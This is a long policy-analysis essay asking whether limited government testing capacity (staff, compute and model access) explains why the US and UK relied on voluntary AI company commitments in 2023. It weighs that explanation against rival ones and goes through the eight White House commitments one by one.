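# Government technical capacity and the reliance on voluntary AI commitments in 2023

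## What is the claim about government capacity, and how can it be tested?

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise from an AI developer to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. In 2023 the United States and Britain relied mainly on such promises in dealing with the companies that build the most capable AI models. One explanation is that the two governments had no evaluators, computing power or model access of their own, so they had to take the developers' word. This is probably partly true, but several other explanations fit the same events.

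OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as taking part. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made further promises, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

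### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best available at the time, so the boundary moves as new models are released. Officials drew it in different places. The governments at Bletchley included models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any already released, which excludes GPT-4.

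An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might set the model a few hundred questions on handling viruses and compare its score with that of trained biologists. Red-teaming is less structured. People look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm, for instance by persuading a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse. Both need compute, meaning specialised chips and running time. Testing takes far less compute than training, but long tasks are still expensive to repeat often enough for a reliable average. Even a well-equipped tester gets an incomplete answer, because scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evaluation gap".

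How much a tester can learn also depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. At the lowest level, the tester has no access before release and must use the same product as everyone else. The product's safeguards then hide what the underlying model could do, limits on use may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result, and any danger is found only after the public has the model. Black-box access lets the tester question the model before release and read its answers, sometimes using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written, which makes measurements less noisy. White-box access is full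 access, which lets the tester inspect the network's internal activity and retrain the model. This can bring out abilities that questions alone would miss.

Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model, and time with it, as separate from access. Even in 2025, the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Capacity and authority

Technical capacity is the skilled staff, compute and model access that let a government test AI models itself. Legal authority is the power under the law to require a company to provide information or access, or to make changes. People often confuse the two, understandably, because a government that lacks both will behave in much the same way whichever one is the main constraint.

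In practice, governments have developed the legal power to demand test results separately from the capacity to run tests. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a wartime authority, to make companies hand over the results of their safety tests. Ben Buchanan, his special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast, in June 2024 that the government's own testing of the companies' models, by its new safety institute, would start that summer, more than half a year after the order. Britain set up an institute at Bletchley to build public capability for testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but passed no law obliging developers to submit to it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI regulation that has since been revised, says that neither country went as far as requiring companies to use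 the evaluation tools that the two governments were building.

The gap between the two kinds of power has lasted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on six dimensions and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The assessment rests on public information up to August 2026, so it captures what governments have announced better than what their staff can do, and it cannot establish how things stood in 2023. It does suggest that a government can set up an office without being able to test a model.

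A government can pay for staff and compute, but it can get access to an unreleased model only from the developer or through a law that compels the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access still depends in practice on the developer's discretion. A government that says it lacked the capacity to test a model may therefore have lacked the authority to obtain it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a way to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of authority. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Meta had already released some of its most advanced models in this form by July 2023. Governments needed no permission to test those models, so any government that did not test them lacked staff, compute or interest.

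### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim is that governments used voluntary commitments because they could not test models themselves. On this view, a binding rule on dangerous models needs a measurable threshold, and enforcing it needs someone in government who can check the company's measurements. Officials who lack these write a promise in general terms and leave the measuring to the company that makes it. The claim implies that the White House would have tried for something binding in July 2023 if it had had a strong team of evaluators, enough compute and access to models before release.

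The weak form of the claim is that governments' limited technical capacity shaped what the commitments contained and left them unable to check whether companies kept them, whatever the reason for choosing voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the outcome this claim is meant to explain, in which the companies define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

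The strong form assumes that governments will not legislate on what they cannot measure, which is doubtful. Legislatures quite often pass laws before hiring the inspectors. They can also make companies pay for outside auditors, or write reporting and liability rules that need no model testing. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) gave the best early statement of the capacity problem in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Clark worked at Anthropic, which would sign the July commitments two years later. They argued that governments lacked the detailed and timely information they needed to govern AI, and urged them to build their own measurement teams. Without such teams, they expected AI deployments to take policymakers by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They therefore expected the shortage to produce more law, though of poor quality, rather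 than the voluntary commitments that the strong form predicts.

Their other forecast fits the weak form of the claim better. They expected private companies to fill the gap by funding measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

### Rival explanations

At least six other accounts compete with the capacity claim, and none of them excludes it or the others.

The simplest explanation for relying on voluntary commitments is that the administration had no legal authority to do more. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government could not compel companies to publish details of their training data, and that Congress would ultimately have to decide what it could compel. Writers at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had no statutory power over the content of the commitments. The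 Defense Production Act complicates this explanation, because it was already law in July 2023 and the administration waited until October to use it.

A second explanation is that Congress was deadlocked. Three days after the July announcement, Axios (2023) called getting a bipartisan AI bill to the president's desk an incredibly difficult task, and a researcher at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said that going beyond voluntary frameworks would take congressional action. Tech Policy Press suggested that the commitments might well have been the strongest step available in a country where party politics often blocks rules on AI. If this explanation is right, hiring more government evaluators would not have led to binding rules, because Congress would still have lacked the votes.

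Speed is another possible reason for relying on voluntary commitments. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the commitments were an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. Company chiefs came to the White House in May and the promises were public in July, sooner than a statute could be expected to pass. A government with excellent testers might still prefer a quick promise if it meant to legislate later.

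Fear of falling behind foreign competitors would also have given officials a reason to avoid binding rules, regardless of what they could measure. The White House said it wanted to help America lead in responsible innovation, and Buchanan said the administration did not want to limit AI's potential unduly. Neither remark proves that rivalry was the deciding factor.

Critics at the time focused on industry influence. One told Tech Brew (2023) that government should regulate in the public interest and not compromise with companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggested that the promises might forestall regulation, since Congress would feel less urgency if the companies complied voluntarily. The evidence for simple industry capture is mixed, though. Microsoft's president supported a licensing regime for highly capable models on the day the commitments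 were announced, and O'Brien and Miller reported concern among smaller firms that regulation would favour the largest companies.

Uncertainty about what to regulate is the explanation hardest to separate from a lack of government capacity. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act before the evidence is in risk useless rules and those who wait risk serious harm. The July commitments describe safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes both problems, listing fixed government pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles alongside technical questions that nobody can yet answer. It also concedes that any body that tries to govern AI, public or private, will struggle to hire experts. The two explanations can be separated by comparing governments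 with developers. If the companies' own testers could already measure dangerous abilities while officials could not, governments lacked capacity. If the companies could not measure them either, a fully staffed government laboratory would have faced the same uncertainty.

### Four predictions

If limited technical capacity led the government to rely on voluntary commitments, officials should have given it as a reason. Statements from the time that the government accepted promises because it had nobody to test the models would support the claim. Consistently giving other reasons, such as missing powers, Congress or the need for speed, would count against it, and Buchanan's answers in 2024 lean that way. Both kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. Officials have a strong incentive to blame Congress rather than admit ignorance, so their not mentioning capacity is little evidence against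 the claim. Records from inside the negotiations would be much better evidence than interviews. At Bletchley, governments announced plans to invest in public testing capability, which implies that they saw a gap but not that the gap was why any of them had relied on voluntary commitments.

If the strong form is right, governments equally short of testers should also have chosen promises over law. This is the most useful of the predictions because it compares governments with similar capacity but different laws, politics and industries. A government with no more evaluators than Washington that still wrote binding rules for the same models would seriously weaken the strong form. In July 2023, as Morrison Foerster noted, the EU was negotiating its AI Act and China had just issued rules on generative AI, so both are candidates. Either case counts only if the government was as short of capacity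 as the United States. Its rules must also have covered frontier models and required something that only a tester could verify, which excludes a duty to file paperwork. Such a counterexample would not affect the weak form, which makes no claim about the choice between promises and law.

If governments relied on voluntary commitments because they lacked technical capacity, binding rules should follow as that capacity grows. The White House presented its commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper published the same month, argued that self-regulation was probably insufficient for frontier models but could help to build the infrastructure that formal rules need. It would count against the prediction if government testing teams grew for years while the commitments stayed voluntary, or if binding law arrived before the testing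 teams did. The EU may be an example of the second case, since Buchanan remarked in June 2024 that much of the detail of the AI Act had gone to an office that the EU was still setting up. The test is imprecise because legislation is slow, and a failure to legislate within a year shows nothing. By the end of 2026, three years after the British institute was founded, it seems reasonable to expect at least some movement towards binding rules.

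If the claim is right, the commitments should leave testing to the companies. A text that gave government testers a role, or set a threshold that officials could measure, would be strong evidence against even the weak form of the claim. Finding that the text leaves testing to the companies is much weaker evidence for the claim, because industry influence could produce the same text, since a company that helps write its own commitments will also want to keep testing in-house. Comparing two risks within the July text is a better test. The US government has employed nuclear weapons experts for generations but had very few language model experts in 2023, so if lack of expertise determined the terms, the commitments should treat radiological risks differently from a model's ability to copy itself. The text lists both as things for the companies to red-team. This seems to count against lack of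 expertise as the whole explanation, although weapons experts without access to the model could not have tested it either.

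## What could governments test for themselves in early 2023?

To test GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, a government needed staff, compute and access to the model. The United States, Britain and the European Commission did not all lack the same thing. Of their shortages, officials best documented Britain's lack of chips, which mattered least for testing.

### Staff

Only Britain published a precise count of its frontier AI researchers. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the government created that year to evaluate AI risks, issued its first progress report in September. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that when he arrived in June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April, so the department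 had none in March. Even in June it probably had nobody testing AI models, since Rajkumar's job was to advise the Secretary of State on AI policy, according to Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), the Taskforce's successor.

The count covers one department. GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the defence laboratories also employ machine-learning specialists but do not publish how many. Hogarth also had a reason to choose a low starting point, because he was using it to measure his own progress, and after 11 weeks he could report 50 years of combined experience. But he named the one researcher, which makes the claim hard to fudge. The Taskforce's hurry to hire also suggests that Whitehall had no team of language-model testers elsewhere.

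There seems to be no such count for the United States. The Biden administration later chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the work. NIST is a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does not regulate. For more than a century it had been best known for its work in the physical sciences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). It also had experience testing other people's software. Since 2000 it had run trials of commercial face-recognition programs, scoring the algorithms that companies submitted on the same set of images. For general-purpose AI, though, it had little more than the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary document that helps companies organise their own handling of risk. The framework contains no test that an official could run on a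 model.

In October 2023 Biden's executive order told NIST to write guidelines for testing and red-teaming AI models, and the agency's response is the best evidence of what it lacked. Its director, Laurie Locascio, said in The Messenger's *The Overworked, Underfunded Agency At The Center of Biden’s Sweeping AI Plan* (2023) that the 3,600-person agency would hire, take volunteers, borrow experts from other agencies and universities, and reassign staff from teams applying AI to robotics and materials science. It had also asked the big AI companies to send experts. NIST would not have needed most of this if it had already employed a group of language-model testers. Locascio did say that she had money for a good deal of hiring and that some of the world's leading red-teamers wanted to join, so the shortage could be fixed.

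The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had no testers because it coordinates agencies and writes policy, such as its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, and runs no laboratories. The Energy Department came closest to having a team. Its national laboratories employ thousands of scientists, including nuclear weapons designers and the people who program some of the world's fastest computers. It is unclear how many of them could have evaluated a language model in March 2023. Lower pay made it harder for all of these employers to compete for experts. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reported that Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, complained of a shortage of AI talent in government and said that private laboratories lured experts away with much higher wages.

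There is even less evidence about the European Commission. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had researchers who studied AI, but the office that would later oversee general-purpose models did not yet exist. In October 2023, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce claimed to be building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. The claim was self-promotional, and the Taskforce could not have known about classified work elsewhere. If it was roughly right, neither the US government nor any large EU member state had such a team even half a year after GPT-4's release.

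### NIST's money and buildings

NIST's facilities were also in poor condition. In February 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated that restoring them just to their original state would cost $834 million, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). The committee blamed years of insufficient funding. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, listed some of the damage. A power failure had destroyed a $6 million electron microscope, and a water leak had destroyed another worth $2.5 million. A second leak had permanently degraded a $10 million facility for extremely precise mass measurements. On 4 March, ten days before GPT-4 came out, Locascio told a scientific conference that her staff worked in facilities "decaying and flooding every day", Research Professional News' *National Institute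 of Standards and Technology director raises concerns* (2023) reported.

A year later little had improved. A panel of outside experts found in January 2024 that NIST's physics laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, needed hundreds of millions of dollars of repairs, though Taylor (2024) noted that they still produced world-class research. That March, the Washington Post published a bleaker account, relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, of buckets under leaking roofs and shop-bought dehumidifiers. The former acting director who described these conditions had left the agency in 2018, so his account is better evidence of how long the problem had lasted than of its state in 2024. Congress then cut the agency's facilities funding by about 60 per cent, according to Donovan and Vaughn (2025). NIST director Locascio told a House committee that the agency had frozen hiring (AIP, *NIST Director Testifies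 on Budget Challenges*, 2024).

Leaks at NIST can disrupt precise physical measurements, but they don't prevent anyone from testing a chatbot, which takes a computer and an internet connection. They mattered for AI because a new testing team had to compete with the repairs for money. The repair backlog was about five times the $163 million increase that Biden had requested for the whole agency, and most of that increase was not for AI. Jeff Greene, a former senior NIST official, told The Messenger that asking for more money was not in the agency's culture.

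### Compute

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) appeared in March, from an expert panel under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google. The panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine dedicated to AI. Its researchers shared fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which were then a standard tool for AI work. Public machines elsewhere were much larger. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

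| | Fastest public machine, November 2022 | A100 chips in public machines |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier, 1,102 petaflops | 6,000 in one machine, Perlmutter |
| European Union | LUMI in Finland, 309 petaflops | 14,000 in one machine, Leonardo in Italy |
| United Kingdom | ARCHER2, 20 petaflops | fewer than 1,000 in total |

The US Energy Department runs both American machines. Frontier uses AMD accelerators rather than A100s, so the A100 count understates what the department had. The two European machines belong to a joint programme of the EU and its member states, and the Commission could not simply take them over. All of these machines also serve climate scientists, chemists and physicists.

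A government's supercomputers are not necessarily available to the people testing AI. When NIST set up an AI institute, Amazon contributed $5 million of computing resources to it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, although another federal department owned the fastest computer in the world.

The review panel considered how much compute Britain needed for research and training, not how much it would need to test models. It compared Britain with companies that train models, such as OpenAI, which used 10,000 chips in 2020, and Meta, which used 21,400 in 2022. It also cited Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need around 100,000 to be truly competitive with private laboratories. The panel asked for at least 3,000 so that academics could explore ideas and train large language models at the same time.

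BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, takes far less computing power to test than it took to train. French researchers trained it on 384 A100s for four months, or about 1.1 million chip-hours, but it fits on a single server with eight of the larger A100s. If a test of several hundred questions, with repeats, kept that server busy for a full day, it would use 192 chip-hours, less than one five-thousandth of the training run. At a few dollars per chip-hour from a commercial cloud provider, the day would have cost under $1,000. British public machines were busy, and one of them had no free time for six months ahead, but a department that wanted eight chips could have rented them.

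A tester needs no special chips for a closed model such as GPT-4, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the tester sends questions over the internet. Compute becomes a limit in white-box work. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted compute for this purpose and arranged to get it through a data science team in the Prime Minister's office. With closed models, a government reaches that limit only after it has gained access to the model's internals.

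In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues objected that the review lacked an adequate strategy for governing the use of compute. Among other things, they wanted the government to require AI companies to report their training runs, and possibly to apply for a licence for them in future. That would have cost little and shown officials what the companies were building, which no public supercomputer could do.

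The main American plan of the time had similar aims to the British review. Congress had asked in 2020 for a roadmap for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data. It would let researchers outside well-funded companies and universities do cutting-edge work, which they often could not. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) announced the finished roadmap on 24 January. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current. The organisation running the resource would need another $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force wanted at least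 one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

In March 2023 all this was still a proposal, and the first step was for Congress to authorise and fund the programme. The task force intended it for researchers and students at universities, non-profits, start-ups and small businesses, so it would not have given the government a testing team. The task force did expect wider access to help research on auditing and testing AI, so some independent testers might eventually have benefited.

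### Access

There is no public evidence that any government tested GPT-4 before its release. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the non-profit ARC Evals had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic before release to assess whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Early access for outside testers was therefore possible in principle.

Governments later presented their testing of AI models as new, which suggests that they were starting from nothing in early 2023. GPT-4 was already on sale when the British Prime Minister announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving the Taskforce "deep model access". Britain's AI Safety Institute did not report that it had begun testing models before deployment until early 2024, when its team was almost eight months old. In Washington, Buchanan said, the government's own testing was due to start in the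 summer of 2024.

This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out a private demonstration or briefing for intelligence officials. But a demonstration is a poor substitute for a test because the company picks the questions.

That left governments with the public product. In March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on messages, and ran a waiting list for programmers who wanted to connect their own software to it. An official with a subscription could still learn a good deal. A government expert on pathogens could have spent an afternoon asking about them and judged whether the answers went beyond what a search engine finds. Others could have tried to get the model to answer questions it had refused, or checked how often it got the rules on welfare benefits wrong. The public product's faults are also worth knowing because it is the version most people will use.

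The cap on messages hindered testers, as did the product's safeguards. At 25 messages every three hours, for example, a single account would need 60 hours to ask the model 500 questions once each. The developer could also change the model during the test. Weapons scientists could not type a classified detail into a company's website to see whether the model would confirm it.

Governments seem to have run few of the tests open to them. British officials writing a paper on frontier AI risks that year drew on extensive contact with experts and on desk research between April and September (Government Office for Science [GO-Science], 2023). Over 50 experts contributed. GPT-4 was on sale throughout those months, and anyone with a rented server could run BLOOM, so lack of access did not prevent testing.

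### The scarcest of the three

If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 to governments in February 2023, a month before its release, the US government could probably have run useful tests on it. The Energy Department's laboratories had weapons experts and skilled programmers, NIST had long experience of scoring other people's software, and compute was plentiful. The tests might have been slow and clumsy, and there is no evidence that anyone had a team ready to run them. Even so, access to models seems to have been scarcer in the United States than specialised staff or compute, with staff a close second.

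In Britain, nobody in the responsible department could have taken up the offer. Staff were the scarcest input there, despite the attention the compute shortage received. Staff were probably the European Commission's scarcest input too, though that is harder to judge. Europe had the chips, but its experience with large language models was largely in national research groups, such as the French one behind BLOOM, so the Commission would have had to borrow people.

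Britain best fits the claim that governments relied on voluntary commitments because they lacked technical capacity. However, its Taskforce went from 3 years of combined experience to 50 in one summer. The shortage of staff might explain why the government accepted promises in mid-2023, but it is a much weaker reason to go on accepting them for years, because a determined government can reduce it so quickly. The American shortage was different, because hiring more staff would not have given Washington access to an unreleased model.

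## Why did the White House settle for voluntary commitments in July 2023?

In the spring of 2023 White House officials asked four AI chief executives for ideas about rules, when they could have asked AI companies to let government experts test their next models. Eleven weeks later President Biden announced a list of promises from AI companies. Bruce Reed, who ran the process, had recently watched Congress fail to pass an online privacy law.

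### How the White House got the promises

Reed was Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's November 2023 profile of him, Congress seemed close to passing comprehensive privacy rules in the summer of 2022. Republicans insisted that the new law override California's, which Reed had helped to write in 2018. Some Democrats, especially Californians such as Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected to replacing their state's law with a federal one that might be far weaker. The White House needed the congressional leaders for other priorities and did not push them, and the bill had failed by the end of the year. According to Politico, the failure strengthened a belief that Congress could not keep pace with the internet. Tech policy then shifted towards the White House, which had limited powers but could use them without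 Congress. Reed and people who had worked with him supplied much of this account, so it may overstate his role.

In the spring of 2023 Reed met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of his colleagues from a non-profit that Reed had helped set up. Harris told him that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. On 4 May Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Anthropic. Politico reported that the White House told the four to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry.

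Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the purpose of the meeting was to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. If he is right, officials had settled on voluntary commitments before they saw any proposals, whereas in Politico's account they had left the form open. They had certainly chosen by 9 June, when Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was already describing commitments in preparation.

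Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to, rather than first deciding what would make the models safe and asking for that. The administration also consulted 20 other governments, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July Biden announced the result in a six-minute speech, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta added to the original four companies. He called the commitments "real" and "concrete" (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

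Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability signed the voluntary commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Several were not trying to build the most capable general-purpose model. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and Scale AI prepares training data. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, when the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

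### The eight commitments

The White House text of July 2023 sorts eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Who would test or check | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To test major new models for misuse, harm to society and national security risks | Company staff and outside experts, under a regime the company designs | None stated |
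| 2. Sharing information | To set up or join a forum on safety standards, dangers and attempts to get round safeguards | Nobody | To talk to the companies "as appropriate" |
| 3. Protecting weights | To guard the trained parameters of unreleased models against hackers and insiders | The company's own security staff | None |
| 4. Reports of flaws | To reward outsiders who find weaknesses | Anyone who takes part, reporting to the company | None |
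| 5. Labelling | To mark AI-made sound and images, and to provide a way of detecting them | Users, with the company's tool | None stated, though standards bodies would help |
| 6. Public reports | To publish each major new model's abilities, limits and safety test results | The company, which writes the report | To read it with everyone else |
| 7. Research on harms | To give priority to work on bias, privacy and similar risks | Nobody | None |
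| 8. Public benefit | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Nobody | None |

The red-teaming promise covers the work that a government tester would otherwise do. Companies agreed to give "significant attention" to several dangers, including help with weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR story, found no clear account of who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen. Its one example of outside testing was a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, where some of the companies would open their systems to testing. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that the commitment set no common series of tests. Two companies could therefore look for the same danger in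 different ways and publish results that nobody could compare. No company promised to hold back a model that did badly.

The only concrete duty on information sharing was to set up or join a forum. The commitments gave governments no right to receive information. The only federal work they named was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is itself voluntary, as an example of a standard the companies might adopt.

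To protect unreleased weights, companies would limit access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and watch for insider threats. They already had good reason to do this, since a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, a figure given by Tim Fist, a researcher quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House fact sheet also said companies should release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre, CNAS's director of studies, called this line a "gaping hole". Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model days earlier, and within a day someone had posted an uncensored version of one variant.

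The promise to reward people who report flaws brings in outside testers, but mostly after a system is released. Companies could meet it by extending their existing bug bounty programmes to cover AI.

The most specific promise was to label AI-generated sound and images. It did not cover text, although the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text, and Caleb Withers of CNAS called this omission a missed opportunity. He also warned that a determined person can usually defeat a watermark by altering the file. The companies left the technical standard for later work with industry and standards bodies.

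The public reports were to include the safety evaluations a company had run, the results of attempts to break the model, and the model's effects on fairness. A company could leave out details of dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Buchanan confirmed in 2024 that companies did not send the reports to the government first, because the commitments were to the public as well as to the president. He said that companies had since published lengthy reports with every major release, which anyone could use to hold them to their word. But outsiders could not learn from a report which tests the company had not run or had left out.

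The last two promises contain no quantity, deadline or test, so it is unclear what would count as breaking them. Under the research promise, companies would empower their trust and safety teams, which work to prevent abuse of their products. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that recent cuts to those teams were a reason for scepticism. Under the public benefit promise, companies would build products they already hoped to sell.

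To fall within scope, a new model had to be "overall more powerful" than the current industry frontier, for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. The text includes no way to measure overall power and does not specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of a later release. If it means the release date, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best rival's without being bound by the red-teaming promise. Fist noted that narrower systems also seemed to fall outside the scope, and he thought it would be close to impossible to secure promises from everyone who could build one.

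The companies said they intended to keep the commitments in force until regulations on substantially the same issues replaced them. They set no end date or review, so how long the commitments lasted depended on Congress or a regulator. The White House evidently expected one of them to act. That October, *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2023) still described the commitments as a "bridge to regulation".

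### The reasons officials gave

Zients came closest to saying that the government lacked capacity. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, he said that legislation would be needed "to build the capacity to have the experts that we need" and then to supply "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". This is better evidence for the capacity claim than anything Buchanan said a year later, because a senior official admitted the shortage at the time.

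Still, Zients did not say that the shortage of experts made the commitments voluntary. He asked Congress for experts and authority together, so on his account a deadlocked Congress would explain the lack of both. He was also arguing for more money and power, which gave him a reason to stress what the government lacked.

Buchanan traced the shortage to AI's origins. Nuclear weapons and space flight grew out of government programmes, he said, whereas private companies developed modern AI. Officials therefore had to work out what relationship to have with companies that already had the expertise.

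Officials most often cited speed as the reason. Zients said in June that the administration was working with companies on a voluntary basis partly because the regulatory process might be too slow. Biden told his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). Politico reported that when critics called the commitments weak, officials answered that this was what was possible in a month.

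The need for speed is not a fully convincing explanation. The process took eleven weeks, and the White House chose the one-month deadline itself. In June, while Reed's office was negotiating, Britain got a promise of model access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Those three companies or their parents were also in talks with Washington, so a few weeks were enough to ask for access. The July text contains no such promise to the United States. One plausible reason is that Washington had no team ready to use it. If so, a lack of capacity affected what American officials asked for, even if it did not determine whether they chose a promise or a law.

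Much of the hurry came from regret about social media. In his July speech, Biden cited it as proof of the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards, and Zients concluded that government had to move fast. Reed had also learned from privacy law not to wait for Congress. Together, these two experiences are enough to explain why the White House sought quick promises, whether or not the government had people who could test AI models.

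Officials also wanted to protect the American lead. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in VOA's *US Works With Artificial Intelligence Companies to Mitigate Risks* that the "North Star" of AI governance should be preserving the country's innovative edge, an emphasis one would expect from a diplomat speaking to an international broadcaster. Inside the White House, according to Politico, economic officials worried that other countries' demands, inspired partly by America's own rules, would smother American companies. Fick also said that government help with the companies' safety tests could include money, though he meant contributing to tests the companies ran, not having the government run them.

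Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, explained the measurement problem by comparing AI with medicines before clinical trials, when a powder might cure or kill the buyer (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, 2023). Trials made it possible to know enough about a drug to use it safely, and she thought AI had yet to reach that point. This points to a shortage of science rather than of government staff, since a company with excellent testers would have faced much the same difficulty. Asked which commitments had been harder to get, Prabhakar did not name one, but she said that market realities limit how far any company can go on its own.

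Reed was less troubled by the technical side. He told Politico that the industry had got away with a lot because people found it complicated, and that making tech policy did not require understanding how "these microscopic things work", only a common-sense view of what was good and bad about a product. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials held back from binding rules because they could not measure the risks, since the person in charge of the policy did not think he needed to measure them. His attitude may help explain why the July text contains so little that anyone could measure.

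The cabinet's own testing was not much more technical. Politico reported that at a meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do.

### Too weak or not voluntary at all

Most critics thought the commitments asked too little. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew that they had "no teeth". She suspected that the White House felt blocked by a split Congress and wanted to look as if it was doing something. She also suggested that the vague wording reflected what the companies were willing to accept, and the way Reed's office drafted the text supports that suggestion. Nonnecke objected that the companies wanted to help write the test others would grade them on. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned that toothless self-regulation would anger members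 of Congress and might lead to badly designed laws.

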